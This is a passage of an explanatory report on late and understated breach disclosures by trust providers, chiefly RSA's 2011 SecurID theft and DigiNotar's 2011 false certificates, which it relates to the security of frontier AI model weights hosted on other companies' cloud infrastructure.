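# Late and understated breach disclosure by trust providers, and what it means for hosted AI model weights

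## What is a trust provider, and which delays matter when one is breached?

A trust provider is a company that holds or issues secrets that its customers' security depends on. Banks, governments and software firms use trust providers to check who is logging in, vouch for websites or store passwords. When intruders break into a trust provider, its customers mostly have to wait for the provider to tell them. Several well-known providers told their customers late or understated the breach. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now depend on other companies in a similar way, because they run those models largely on computers they don't own.

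The main cases involve five companies. RSA, an American security firm, held token seeds, the secret numbers from which its SecurID devices compute short-lived login codes. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, held the keys that signed the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Okta runs logins for other companies, so it handles session tokens, pieces of data that prove a user has already logged in. Anyone who holds a session token can act as that user. LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. Microsoft holds signing keys, secret numbers used to produce digital signatures that other systems accept as proof of origin.

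One theft can affect many customers because their systems let in whoever presents a valid code, signature or token. An intruder who copies a signing key can sign a login for any account the key covers, at any organisation whose systems accept it, and the customer's log records what looks like an ordinary login. A stolen password vault leaves even less for the customer to notice, because the thief can guess the master password on a private machine for as long as it takes.

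Most of these secrets can be cancelled or replaced after a theft. Customers can replace tokens, end sessions and change passwords, and browser makers can stop accepting a certificate authority. But they can't start until they know about the theft, so the timing and wording of the provider's notice matter a great deal.

### Four dates and three delays

Four dates are enough to time a breach: the first known unauthorised access, the provider's recognition that intruders had got into its own systems, the first notice to affected customers, and the first substantially correct account of what the intruders took and how. The gaps between successive dates are, in order, the detection delay, the notification delay and the completion delay.

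An intruder breaks into a hypothetical login company on 3 March. On 24 April the company's security team concludes that someone has broken in. On 4 May the company emails its customers about "suspicious activity" in a support system, and on 13 July it tells them that the intruder copied session tokens, and how.

| Delay | Subtraction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 24 April minus 3 March | 52 days |
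| Notification delay | 4 May minus 24 April | 10 days |
| Completion delay | 13 July minus 4 May | 70 days |

The incident lasts 132 days. Customers know nothing for the first 62. For the next 70, they know that something happened but have no particular reason to end their sessions, the one step that would have helped. The company would seem to have behaved fairly well to anyone who looked only at the ten days between recognition and notice.

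The three delays have different causes. A long detection delay usually points to poor monitoring or a skilled intruder. The notification delay depends mostly on the company's decisions, since by then it knows it has a problem. A complete disclosure requires investigators to have time and surviving records, and managers to be willing to publish the findings.

All four dates in the table are slightly less certain than they look. The date of first access is the earliest that investigators can find, but intruders may have been inside before the oldest surviving log begins, so a detection delay calculated from that date is a minimum.

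Recognition is harder still to date, because outsiders often notice a breach first. Suppose that a customer of the invented company had reported strange logins on 2 April, and that the support staff had blamed a customer error. If recognition means the provider's own conclusion, it still falls on 24 April and the notification delay is still ten days. If it means the customer's warning, the notification delay becomes 32 days and the detection delay shrinks to 30. The total stays the same, but 22 days now count as a failure to notify customers rather than a failure to detect the breach. Neither reading is obviously right. A single odd report may be weak evidence, and a large provider receives many that come to nothing, but it has little excuse for ignoring a detailed report with log entries attached. The sensible convention is to date recognition from the provider's own conclusion and to give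 the date of the first outside warning next to it. Without the second date, a provider could appear to notify faster by being slow to believe its customers.

The date of first notice is the date the provider first told customers affected by the breach. A report to a regulator or a briefing for a few favoured clients does not count. If the provider warned customers in batches, the notification delay can be much longer for the last batch than for the first.

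The fourth date may never come. Logs expire, or the provider never kept them. Lawyers may advise against publishing more, or investigators may run out of evidence while two explanations remain plausible. The completion delay then has no final length and is best recorded as "still open after so many days". Even a date that seems settled can change, because "substantially correct" is a judgement made with hindsight. If new evidence overturns an account a year after its publication, that account no longer ends the completion delay, which has in effect continued throughout that year.

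### Partial notices and misleading ones

A long completion delay is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Staged disclosure means telling customers about a breach in successive notices, as facts emerge or as the provider releases them. Understated disclosure means giving a notice that makes the breach look smaller than the provider knew it was, or smaller than the evidence supported. The two can overlap, since the first notice in a series may understate the breach.

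The invented company could have written on 4 May: "Someone broke into our support system. We do not yet know whether they copied session tokens. Please end all sessions now." That notice would have been incomplete but fair. The company could instead have written that the incident touched a small number of support files and that customers did not need to do anything. If the security team had already found copied tokens, the company understated what it knew. If the team had not yet looked for them, the company understated in the other sense, by claiming more assurance than its evidence could support. This can happen without anyone lying, when a manager is optimistic and the search is unfinished.

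To tell whether a notice understated a breach, a reader has to compare it with what the provider knew on the day it went out. Later corrections alone do not settle this, because an account that grows from ten affected customers to a thousand may reflect either new findings or findings the provider had from the start.

Much of the difficulty comes from the stock phrase "we have no evidence of access", which means that a search found nothing. Its value depends on how good the search was. Evidence that no access occurred is stronger. An example is a complete log of every attempt to read a file, stored where the intruder could not alter it, with no unexplained reads.

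A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before anyone looks, that an intruder copied a certain file. Let *d* be the probability that copying would have left a trace which investigators would find, and assume that they never find a trace of copying that did not happen. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the intruder copied the file anyway is

0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7].

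With excellent logs, say *d* = 0.95, the chance falls to about 2%. With poor logs, say *d* = 0.2, it falls only to about 26%. With no logs, it stays at 30%, because the investigators have learned nothing. The provider could truthfully send customers the same sentence in all three cases. To decide how much weight to give it, a customer has to ask which logs existed, how far back they went and whether the intruder could have changed them.

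### Model weights on other companies' computers

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are stored in large files, which a computer has to load into the memory of its chips before it can answer questions. Every data centre that serves a model therefore needs a copy of all or part of its weights. Hosted weights are weights stored or run on computers that a company other than the lab owns or operates.

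A company that hosts a lab's model weights is a trust provider to the lab. It has the weights on its machines, and often runs the login systems and stores the encryption keys that guard them. In one respect the lab is worse off than a customer of RSA or LastPass, who can make a stolen token or password useless by replacing it. The lab cannot cancel stolen weights, so the copy keeps working. Early notice still lets the lab stop further copying, close the route the attacker used, and warn others who may be at risk.

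OpenAI hosts its models with a growing number of cloud providers. Microsoft was once the only one. OpenAI then signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) for clusters designed both to serve ChatGPT and to train next-generation models (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement that keeps Microsoft as the primary cloud partner but lets OpenAI serve its products from any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so its interest in them extends beyond hosting.

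Other companies host OpenAI through Stargate, its umbrella name for large data-centre projects. OpenAI lists Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as Stargate partners. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, would hold 450,000 Nvidia chips at full capacity, and that OpenAI also had an infrastructure deal with Google. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave would supply 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. OpenAI originally planned to own Stargate sites jointly with its partners. It now prefers to lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which cites the Financial Times.

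Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses several suppliers. In April 2026 it called AWS its primary training and cloud provider, and said it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Customers can also buy access to Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) listed those three companies as its main cloud suppliers, along with deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among the different clouds and chips. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but probably also means that more places hold a copy of the weights.

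Some of these arrangements could end quickly. Under the cloud agreement in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic rents capacity in two data-centre clusters through May 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) points out that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Other hosts are fairly new to guarding something this valuable. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years at Nscale's West Virginia campus. The report came weeks before the London company was due to list its shares.

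A lab's weights may still be hosted by another company even when the lab has its "own" data centres. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in sites in Texas and New York, custom built for it with Fluidstack. Under a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, as Forlini describes. Anthropic will lease the computing from them, so weights on those machines are still hosted weights. Google, by contrast, runs its own models in its own data centres, and it also rents machines to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

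Outsiders also cannot draw up a full list of hosts. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the American securities regulator. Of the eighteen relationships they counted, only four were ones in which both sides named each other. Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, names Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic does not name Akamai in the prospectus. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers only to "a private company". The filings cover financial relationships, and a computing contract does not show whether a lab's strongest model ever runs at a given site. Still, someone who reads about a break-in at a data-centre company may be unable to tell whether a frontier lab is a customer.

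### What an operator can reach

In an ordinary cloud, the operator controls nearly every layer beneath the lab's software. Its staff can touch the servers and disks. Its administrators run the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. On standard hardware, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of the programs running above it. The administrators also run the systems that create machines, grant permissions and copy disks. Encryption protects stored files if only the lab holds the key, but the weights must be decrypted while the chips compute with them. Special hardware can shield that memory even from the operator, though this protection also has limits.

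A partner that manages only a building has narrower reach. Its staff may control the doors, power and cables but have no administrator's login, although physical access to a machine is still a serious matter. The labs' public announcements cover capacity and cost but give little information about who holds which rights at which site. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business, but the worry, as Forlini reports it, concerns Anthropic's operations and computing needs rather than these companies reading the weights.

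The more pressing worry is an intruder who takes over an operator's administrative systems and gains access to whatever the operator could reach. Most traces of the break-in would be in the operator's own logs, and a lab sees only what the operator chooses to share from them with customers.

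## What did RSA tell its SecurID customers in 2011, and what did it leave out?

RSA's customers bought SecurID tokens so that a thief who had learned an employee's password still couldn't log in. A token is a small key fob that displays a six-digit code, which changes every 30 or 60 seconds. To log in, the employee types a personal PIN followed by the current code. In the *RSA Token Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* for staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a user with the PIN a3baa3ba whose token shows 794573 types a3baa3ba794573.

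### How a seed becomes a login code

Each token contains its own secret seed, and the customer's login server has a copy, filed under the token's serial number. Token and server each put the seed and the current time through the same function and reduce the result to six digits:

code = F(seed, time)

If the two codes match, the server accepts the login. Seeing a single code isn't enough to work out the seed, but anyone who has the seed can compute every code the token will ever show.

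RSA had its own records of serial numbers and seeds. A thief with those records would still lack the list of which employee carries which token and the employees' PINs, which only the customer has. *More RSA SecurID Reactions* (Securology, 2011), a post on a security blog, described how a fake login page could reveal which token an employee carries. If the thief has the seeds of all 40 million or so tokens then in use and tricks an employee into typing a code, about 40 tokens will be showing that code, because there are a million possible codes. If the employee types the next code as well, the expected number of wrong tokens that match both is 40 divided by a million, or 0.00004, so two codes are almost certain to identify the token. The fake page also captures the PIN, because the employee types it in front of the code.

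An attacker who captures an employee's login code can use it for only about a minute. If the attacker also has the token seeds, they can keep logging in as that employee until the customer replaces the token or changes the PIN.

### The first letter

In 2021, former RSA executives Sam Curry and Dave Castignola described the discovery to Malicious Life, a security podcast that covered the breach jointly with Wired magazine. On Monday 14 March 2011, an employee noticed an odd stream of data leaving RSA's servers and shut down production. Investigators found that the data included an encrypted file of secret SecurID material, and by Wednesday morning they were sure RSA had been breached. At a meeting that day, one executive pointed out that no law or contract obliged RSA to say anything, but Art Coviello, the executive chairman, overruled the suggestion to stay silent. RSA published an open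 letter just after four o'clock on Thursday 17 March. It therefore disclosed the breach about a day after confirming it, a very short delay (Curry remembers 21 hours, while the podcast's narrator says about 30).

The detection delay is less certain. *18 Days From 0day to 8K* (Carr, 2011) dates the attackers' exploit to 28 February, which would put the break-in at most 16 days before RSA recognised it. But Curry recalled an incident in mid-February that staff thought they had contained, and he didn't say whether the same intruders were behind it. He also said analysts had been watching one group of intruders and planned to evict them "on the 15th". If he meant 15 March, RSA knew it had intruders before the Wednesday meeting.

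RSA's parent company, EMC (2011), filed the letter with the US securities regulator. Coviello wrote that an "extremely sophisticated" attack had extracted "certain information" from RSA's systems, some of it related to SecurID. He said he was confident that this information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, although it could weaken the product "as part of a broader attack". EMC told investors that it expected no material effect on its financial results.

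In a separate note sent directly to customers, RSA urged immediate action and made nine general recommendations, including strong PINs, fewer administrator privileges, up-to-date software and more care with suspicious emails. It did not recommend replacing tokens. A contributor to Shostack + Friends Blog (2011) complained that the list would suit any organisation's security programme. RSA also held a conference call, but a reader commenting on Mohan's *RSA Breach Notification* (2011) thought the speakers were reading from a script and said they took no questions. The security manager of a Midwestern bank told Dark Reading (2011) that the bank would be "extraordinarily vigilant" about its access controls until it learned more.

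The US National Security Agency was more specific. Its Information Assurance Directorate (2011) told users not to rely on SecurID alone for critical applications. It suggested that administrators keep remote access off until an employee phoned to ask for it, and check past remote logins with the employees concerned.

### The notes behind the customer login

On 21 March RSA released a second note and a list of questions and answers, both of which only customers could open. One question was "Have my SecurID token records been taken?" RSA replied that, for its customers' security, it was "not releasing any additional information about what was taken".

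The rest of the document contained clues to what the intruders had taken. RSA asked customers to watch for unusual numbers of failed logins and for cases in which the server demanded a second code. Securology, which reproduced much of the text, pointed out that customers would see these signs if someone had working codes but was guessing PINs or trying to match tokens to users. RSA had also interrupted its token shipments. Rich (2011), in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*, reasoned from the advice to use long PINs, which would be pointless if the intruders could break the login server itself. Both writers concluded that the intruders had almost certainly taken token records.

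So specialists could work out the likely answer within five days. This was probably less useful to an ordinary customer, who would have had to justify replacing thousands of tokens based on a blogger's inference that RSA declined to confirm.

The same document shows why Coviello's sentence about a "direct attack" was literally true. RSA explained that a successful direct attack required every piece of information about the token, the customer, the user and the PIN, and that it had never held some of these. By that definition, no theft from RSA could enable a direct attack, so the sentence would have been true even if the intruders had copied every seed RSA had. Customers therefore could not tell from it whether the seeds had been stolen. A commenter called Nicko defended the narrow reading on the Shostack blog, arguing that a thief with the seeds would still need the PIN and the link between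 user and serial number.

The reassurance was still misleading. Customers had paid for two independent checks, but with the seeds stolen, a thief who had identified a user's token needed only the PIN to get into the account. Some accounts had no PIN or password, and Rich advised customers to consider disabling those accounts.

RSA warned of a broader attack, and a customer who read the whole letter carefully had reason to worry. But by Curry's account, RSA knew before it wrote the letter that secret SecurID material had left its systems, and did not know whether the intruders also had the key to decrypt it. RSA could have told customers both things, but it chose a sentence that sounded like good news. The letter therefore understated the breach, even though all of it may have been true.

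### The account of 1 April

Two weeks later Uri Rivner, RSA's head of new technologies, published a much franker post about how the intruders got in. They had emailed a spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of low-level employees. According to iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*, the email went to the junk folder, but one employee was intrigued enough to retrieve and open it. The file exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to install Poison Ivy, a program that gives an outsider remote control of a computer.

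Wanner (2011) called Rivner's post a very good summary in *RSA/EMC*, and Virus Bulletin (2011) praised RSA for its openness. Other companies could learn from the post how to block a similar email, but SecurID customers learned nothing new about their tokens because Rivner added nothing to what RSA had already disclosed about the stolen data.

### Lockheed Martin

On 21 May, 65 days after the first letter, the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. Lockheed Martin (2011) announced a week later that it had noticed the attack almost immediately and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. It did not mention RSA then, but in a later email to reporters, quoted in The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011), it called the theft from RSA "a direct contributing factor". Officials told the New York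 Times that the hackers had combined some of the stolen information with other techniques to piece together the coded password of a contractor who had access to Lockheed's system. This was the kind of "broader attack" that Coviello had described in March.

Reports differ on how many tokens Lockheed replaced. Early coverage put the number at 90,000, which Packet Storm's *March RSA Hack Hits Lockheed, Remote Systems Breached* attributes to an unnamed source and Engadget's *RSA SecureID hackers may have accessed Lockheed Martin trade secrets, cafeteria menus* reports without a source. The lower figure, 45,000, is better supported. In Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*, a Lockheed spokesperson says the new tokens are for employees who regularly need remote access and that others might get access later. The 90,000 figure may have included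 tokens for those other employees, but nobody has confirmed that.

Two other defence contractors may have been targets. L-3 Communications reportedly warned its staff that hackers were using the stolen SecurID data against it, and Northrop Grumman reportedly suspended remote access to its network. RSA confirmed only the Lockheed case.

Rick Moy of the testing firm NSS Labs put some of the blame on Lockheed. In ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, he says that Lockheed's executives had just over two months' warning and did very little about their tokens. That is a reasonable criticism of a company with Lockheed's expertise and enemies, but RSA had not publicly advised anyone to replace tokens, and Lockheed would have needed RSA to supply new ones.

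### The letter of 6 June

Coviello wrote to customers again on 6 June, 81 days after the first letter, and Finextra printed the text. RSA had confirmed on 2 June that someone had used the information taken in March in the attack on Lockheed. Coviello said the attack did not reflect "a new threat or vulnerability" in SecurID, and he still didn't tell customers what the intruders had taken.

He did reveal that RSA had already been replacing tokens for defence companies "on an accelerated timetable". It had judged from the nature of the attack that the intruders wanted defence secrets. RSA therefore considered replacement a sensible precaution for one group of customers while publicly advising everyone else to tighten their PINs and procedures. There was a case for supplying the most likely targets first, since RSA could hardly make 40 million tokens at once, but that doesn't explain why it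 didn't tell its other customers that replacement was under way.

The letter offered new tokens to customers "with concentrated user bases", typically those protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. It offered businesses with many consumers, such as online banks, help with extra checks on suspicious logins instead. According to AFP's *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011), Coviello went further in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, saying RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have". Customers had to ask, however, and *RSA SecurID Do Over*, Ned's post on a Microsoft blog, warned that RSA would not necessarily contact them.

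Bobby Kuzma, who ran a security firm in Florida, argued in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) that RSA should have replaced the tokens immediately. Kuzma had a commercial interest, since the firm was planning to move clients to an RSA competitor. Still, the cost of replacing the tokens does not look prohibitive for a company the size of EMC, RSA's parent. A Gartner analyst estimated $1.30 a token, or about $52 million for all 40 million. SiliconANGLE (2011) later put RSA's bill for replacements and added transaction monitoring at $66 million.

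### Whom did the silence protect?

RSA said it withheld detail because more specific information "could enable others to try to compromise" its customers' systems. Critics replied that the people with the stolen data already knew what it was. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011) that attackers as advanced as RSA described could have worked out how to use it. Customers did not know whether to get new tokens, change PINs or put their login servers behind a firewall. Rich added that stolen seeds help only the attackers who have them, whereas news of an unpatched software flaw helps any attacker who hears it.

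A reader of Rich's post raised one possible exception, that the thieves might not know whose keys they had. The reader suggested that even then, RSA could have announced what share of the seeds was stolen and spoken privately to the affected customers.

Curry's later account gives RSA a somewhat better defence than the one it offered at the time. The intruders attacked again in April, five weeks after the first theft, and Curry came to believe that they wanted the decryption key. If so, announcing that RSA had lost an encrypted file but perhaps not its key might have confirmed to them what to look for. But they could presumably already see that the file was encrypted, so they would have learned little from the announcement. The argument also does not apply to a plain warning to assume that the seeds were compromised. Holding back technical detail may be sensible in general, but here it was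 a weak reason not to tell customers which half of their login might no longer be secure.

### What the intruders took

Later accounts have not settled the question. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, mentions the RSA theft as background. It contradicts what Curry says in Malicious Life's *RSA Breach*, the second of the two podcast episodes.

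| Date | Source | Description of the stolen data |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2011 | Coviello's first letter | "Certain information", some of it related to SecurID |
| 21 March 2011 | RSA's answers to customers | Not enough for an attack without information that customers hold |
| 1 April 2011 | Rivner's post | No further detail |
| 6 June 2011 | Coviello's second letter | SecurID information, since used against Lockheed |
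| 2021 | Curry | Half of the SecurID data, encrypted, probably without the key |
| 2024 | Cyber Safety Review Board | Secret keys used to generate SecurID codes |

Curry says RSA reviewed the evidence in October 2011 and concluded that the intruders had probably never had the key, which would make the breach "probably a non-event". RSA's managers then chose not to tell anyone, because customers had already taken precautions and more news coverage might do more harm.

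Curry's account is hard to reconcile with RSA's own announcement in June, which linked the stolen data to the attack on Lockheed. Data that nobody could decrypt should not have helped the attackers. Coviello did not withdraw the link when he testified to Congress on 4 October. He said in his *Written Testimony* (Coviello, 2011) that RSA knew of one case in which there were indications that the stolen information had been a factor. Curry was speaking ten years later, on a podcast made with the security firm Cybereason, his employer at the time. The June announcement deserves more weight because making it was against RSA's commercial interests. The intruders probably had usable seeds, though the Board gives no technical evidence for its one-sentence description and RSA may have been mistaken about Lockheed.

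If Curry is right, RSA left its customers thinking the breach was worse than it was; otherwise, it never plainly told them that their seeds had been stolen. Either way, the June letter did not complete the disclosure, so the completion delay is at least 81 days and has not ended.

Coviello fairly pointed out in his testimony that RSA detected the attack while it was in progress and could therefore tell customers quickly, whereas outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of the breaches in a Verizon study.

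By October 2011 RSA was blaming a nation state. Curry describes two groups from the same country, one of which had hacked the other, and says RSA was fairly sure from the start that the first was in China. The Board connects the theft to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government that used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read officials' email in 2023. The Board relies partly on Google, which linked at least one entity associated with Storm-0558 to the group behind both the RSA breach and Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. This doesn't prove that the same people carried out all three attacks, but the Aurora intruders also looked for the source code of login systems and for the places where companies kept their login keys.

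## What happened during DigiNotar's six weeks of silence in 2011?

DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority, found false certificates on its systems on 19 July 2011 and made no public statement until 30 August. In the meantime, someone used one of the certificates to intercept traffic meant for Google, almost all of it from people in Iran. By contrast, RSA told its customers about its breach within about a day, though it left out the most important part.

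### What a false certificate does

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends it a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a public key. The site then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides set up an encrypted channel. This only helps if the key belongs to the named site, so a certificate authority checks who is asking for the certificate and then signs it with its own key. Browser makers build in a list of authorities they trust, and any authority on the list can vouch for any site. DigiNotar's customers included Dutch ministries, notaries and lawyers, but a browser in Tehran would still accept its signature on a certificate for Google.

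An attacker with such a certificate also has to divert the victim's traffic. CERT.at (2011), Austria's computer emergency team, pointed out that this is fairly easy on a local network. Attacking many people at once requires tampering with internet routing or with the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. When the victim types Google's address, the tampered DNS directs the browser to the attacker's machine, which presents the false certificate, and the browser shows its usual padlock. In this man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker can read the password as it arrives and can also relay messages to and from the real Google, so that the victim sees a normal inbox.

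An authority that discovers a false certificate can revoke it. Many browsers check for revocation by sending the certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In 2011, servers normally returned "good" for a serial number missing from the authority's records, so a false certificate that had left no record would pass the check.

### From the web server to the signing keys

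Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, gave interim findings on 5 September. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account eleven months later.

The intruder broke in on 17 June through web servers running outdated software with known security holes, worked through the office network, and reached the certificate servers on 1 July. DigiNotar kept those servers in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a double set of doors, but they were much less secure over the network. All of them belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to every one, and Prins judged the password easy to crack.

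DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate each key. DigiNotar seems to have left many of the keys active, because its servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates throughout the period. The intruder could therefore get certificates signed without stealing a key, by controlling a server that could send requests to the device. On 10 July, after eight days of trying, the intruder obtained the first false certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com. By midnight there were 283 false certificates.

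DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records. The check would probably have caught the intruder within a day or so, but it had stopped working. When DigiNotar restored it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch.

### 332 revocations, 531 certificates

Staff revoked 128 false certificates that day. On 20 July they found 129 more, which they revoked the next day, and a script containing a message from the intruder. In the text Prins later printed, the intruder boasts about "how I got full control on your domain controller", the machine that manages logins across the network. On 27 July an outside security firm delivered a report on the break-in, and DigiNotar found and revoked another 75 certificates.

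Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates in the servers' logs. Setting the revocations against the dates of issue gives a running total.

| Date (2011) | Event | Known false certificates still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Intruder obtains 283 | 283 |
| 18 July | A burst of 124 more | 407 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar revokes 128 | 279 |
| 20 July | A second burst of 124 | 403 |
| 21 July | DigiNotar revokes 129 | 274 |
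| 27 July | DigiNotar revokes 75 | 199 |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate used in Iran | 198 |
| 1 September | DigiNotar's server rejects all unknown serial numbers | 0 |

The three July batches total 332, the number of false certificates Fox-IT could recover from DigiNotar's databases, so DigiNotar had apparently revoked everything it could find. It couldn't revoke the other 199 in the ordinary way because they were missing from the databases and the logs recorded only their names, not the serial numbers that revocation requires. Fox-IT's solution was to reverse how DigiNotar's server treated unknown certificates. From 1 September the server returned "revoked" for any serial number the company had no record of issuing, so nobody had to find the missing certificates first. DigiNotar could probably have done the same in July.

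By the end of July, DigiNotar believed, with some grounds, that it had contained the breach. The intruder's last traces date from 24 July, and an outside audit had concluded that DigiNotar had revoked all the false certificates, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement by its American parent company, VASCO. But each search had found certificates that the previous one had missed, which was reason to doubt that the last search was complete. The logs also listed 199 more false certificates than DigiNotar had revoked, so a simple count might have exposed the gap.

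On 28 July DigiNotar learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the validity of a false certificate for Yahoo. It then knew that at least one certificate had probably reached somebody who meant to use it, and it knew some of the names on the others. The full list of names included Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing.

### The interception of Google users

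The certificate used against Google's users was one of the missing 199. On 30 July someone checked its validity three times from an address that Fox-IT also found in the logs of the DigiNotar break-in. (Both Fox-IT timelines put the first check on 27 July, but the detailed log analysis gives the 30th.) Early on 4 August the number of checks rose sharply. DigiNotar's server returned "good" to diverted browsers 654,313 times, at 298,140 internet addresses, until the revocation took effect at 19:09 on 29 August.

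About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Fox-IT sampled the rest and found mainly Tor and other relay services, which hide a user's location. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent a check. Traffic rose and then repeatedly fell away, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had planted false DNS entries that later expired.

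The attacker could have captured passwords, emails and the login cookies Google used to recognise its users. With a cookie, the attacker could open a victim's mailbox and use "lost password" links to take over accounts at Facebook or Twitter. Prins advised everyone in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords. That takes a few minutes, but nobody had told them to do it during August. These people weren't DigiNotar's customers, so a notice to customers would probably not have reached them, and browser makers were the companies best placed to protect them.

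DigiNotar discovered the breach 16 days before the mass interception began. Publishing a list of the fraudulent certificates it had found would not have stopped the attack, because the Google certificate used in it was not among them. Browser makers would have had to stop trusting DigiNotar, or at least the branch that had signed the Google certificate. They did move quickly once they knew. On 30 August, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, the developers of Google's browser blocked 247 individual DigiNotar certificates and two of the intermediate certificates under which it issued others. If DigiNotar had sent a reassuring notice in July, browser makers might have blocked only the individual certificates, but they could at least have asked questions.

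DigiNotar's own server also held evidence of the attack. It received an average of about 25,000 requests a day about the Google certificate, all for a serial number that didn't match DigiNotar's records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that certificate authorities watch for requests with unknown serial numbers.

### How Chrome exposed the certificate

Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on Google's own sites, called certificate pinning. The browser has a built-in list of the keys it will accept for certain sites and refuses any others, even if a trusted authority has signed the certificate. Chrome had pinned Gmail since version 13. DigiNotar was not an accepted signer for Google, so Chrome blocked the connection and displayed a warning.

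On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted the details on a Google support forum, and others soon reported the same thing. Germany's computer emergency team, Cert-Bund, alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

Catching the attack took a lot of luck. The attacker had picked Google, which also made the Chrome browser, and some of the victims used Chrome. Chrome's extra check on Google certificates would not have caught the same attack on Yahoo. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, lets website owners look for certificates issued in their names.

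### What the logs could not show

The figure of 531 is a minimum. DigiNotar's certificate software kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder deleted or altered database records there. On 2 July, someone, presumably the intruder, switched off logging for about eight hours on the server that issued government certificates. The hardware security module kept its own logs, but lost them whenever it was turned off.

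A lack of suspicious entries in these logs therefore showed very little. Hoogstraaten and colleagues described how an intruder could have copied the database and logs, issued more certificates and then restored the copies, leaving no evidence. The intruder might even have made duplicates of genuine certificates, with the same serial numbers and dates, which the new rule of rejecting unknown serial numbers would not have stopped. Investigators could no longer vouch even for certificates that appeared to predate the break-in.

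Prins had been slightly more hopeful in the interim report. The logs on the government certificate server passed their integrity check, and he found no sign of deleted entries, though two serial numbers there matched no known certificate. In the final report, Fox-IT also reported the eight-hour gap and counted 236 unexplained serial numbers across four servers. Software errors may account for some of them, but Fox-IT couldn't tell which.

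Two other sources gave Fox-IT more useful evidence. The firewall's logs, held on a separate machine, let Fox-IT trace connections to the intruder's addresses until 22 July. DigiNotar also reported that the smartcard holding the key for its card-payment certificates had stayed in a vault throughout. If so, nobody could have used that key. The card-payment certificates were the only ones Fox-IT cleared.

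DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee later objected that nobody had proved the forgery of any "qualified" certificates, the kind used for legally binding signatures. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, answered in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that it didn't need such proof, since the intruder had gained access to the server that produced those certificates. The district court agreed in Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013). Nobody could guarantee the certificates, partly because nobody could establish afterwards exactly what the hacker had done. This seems right. Otherwise an authority would benefit from keeping bad logs, because there would be less evidence against it.

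### "Completely unaffected"

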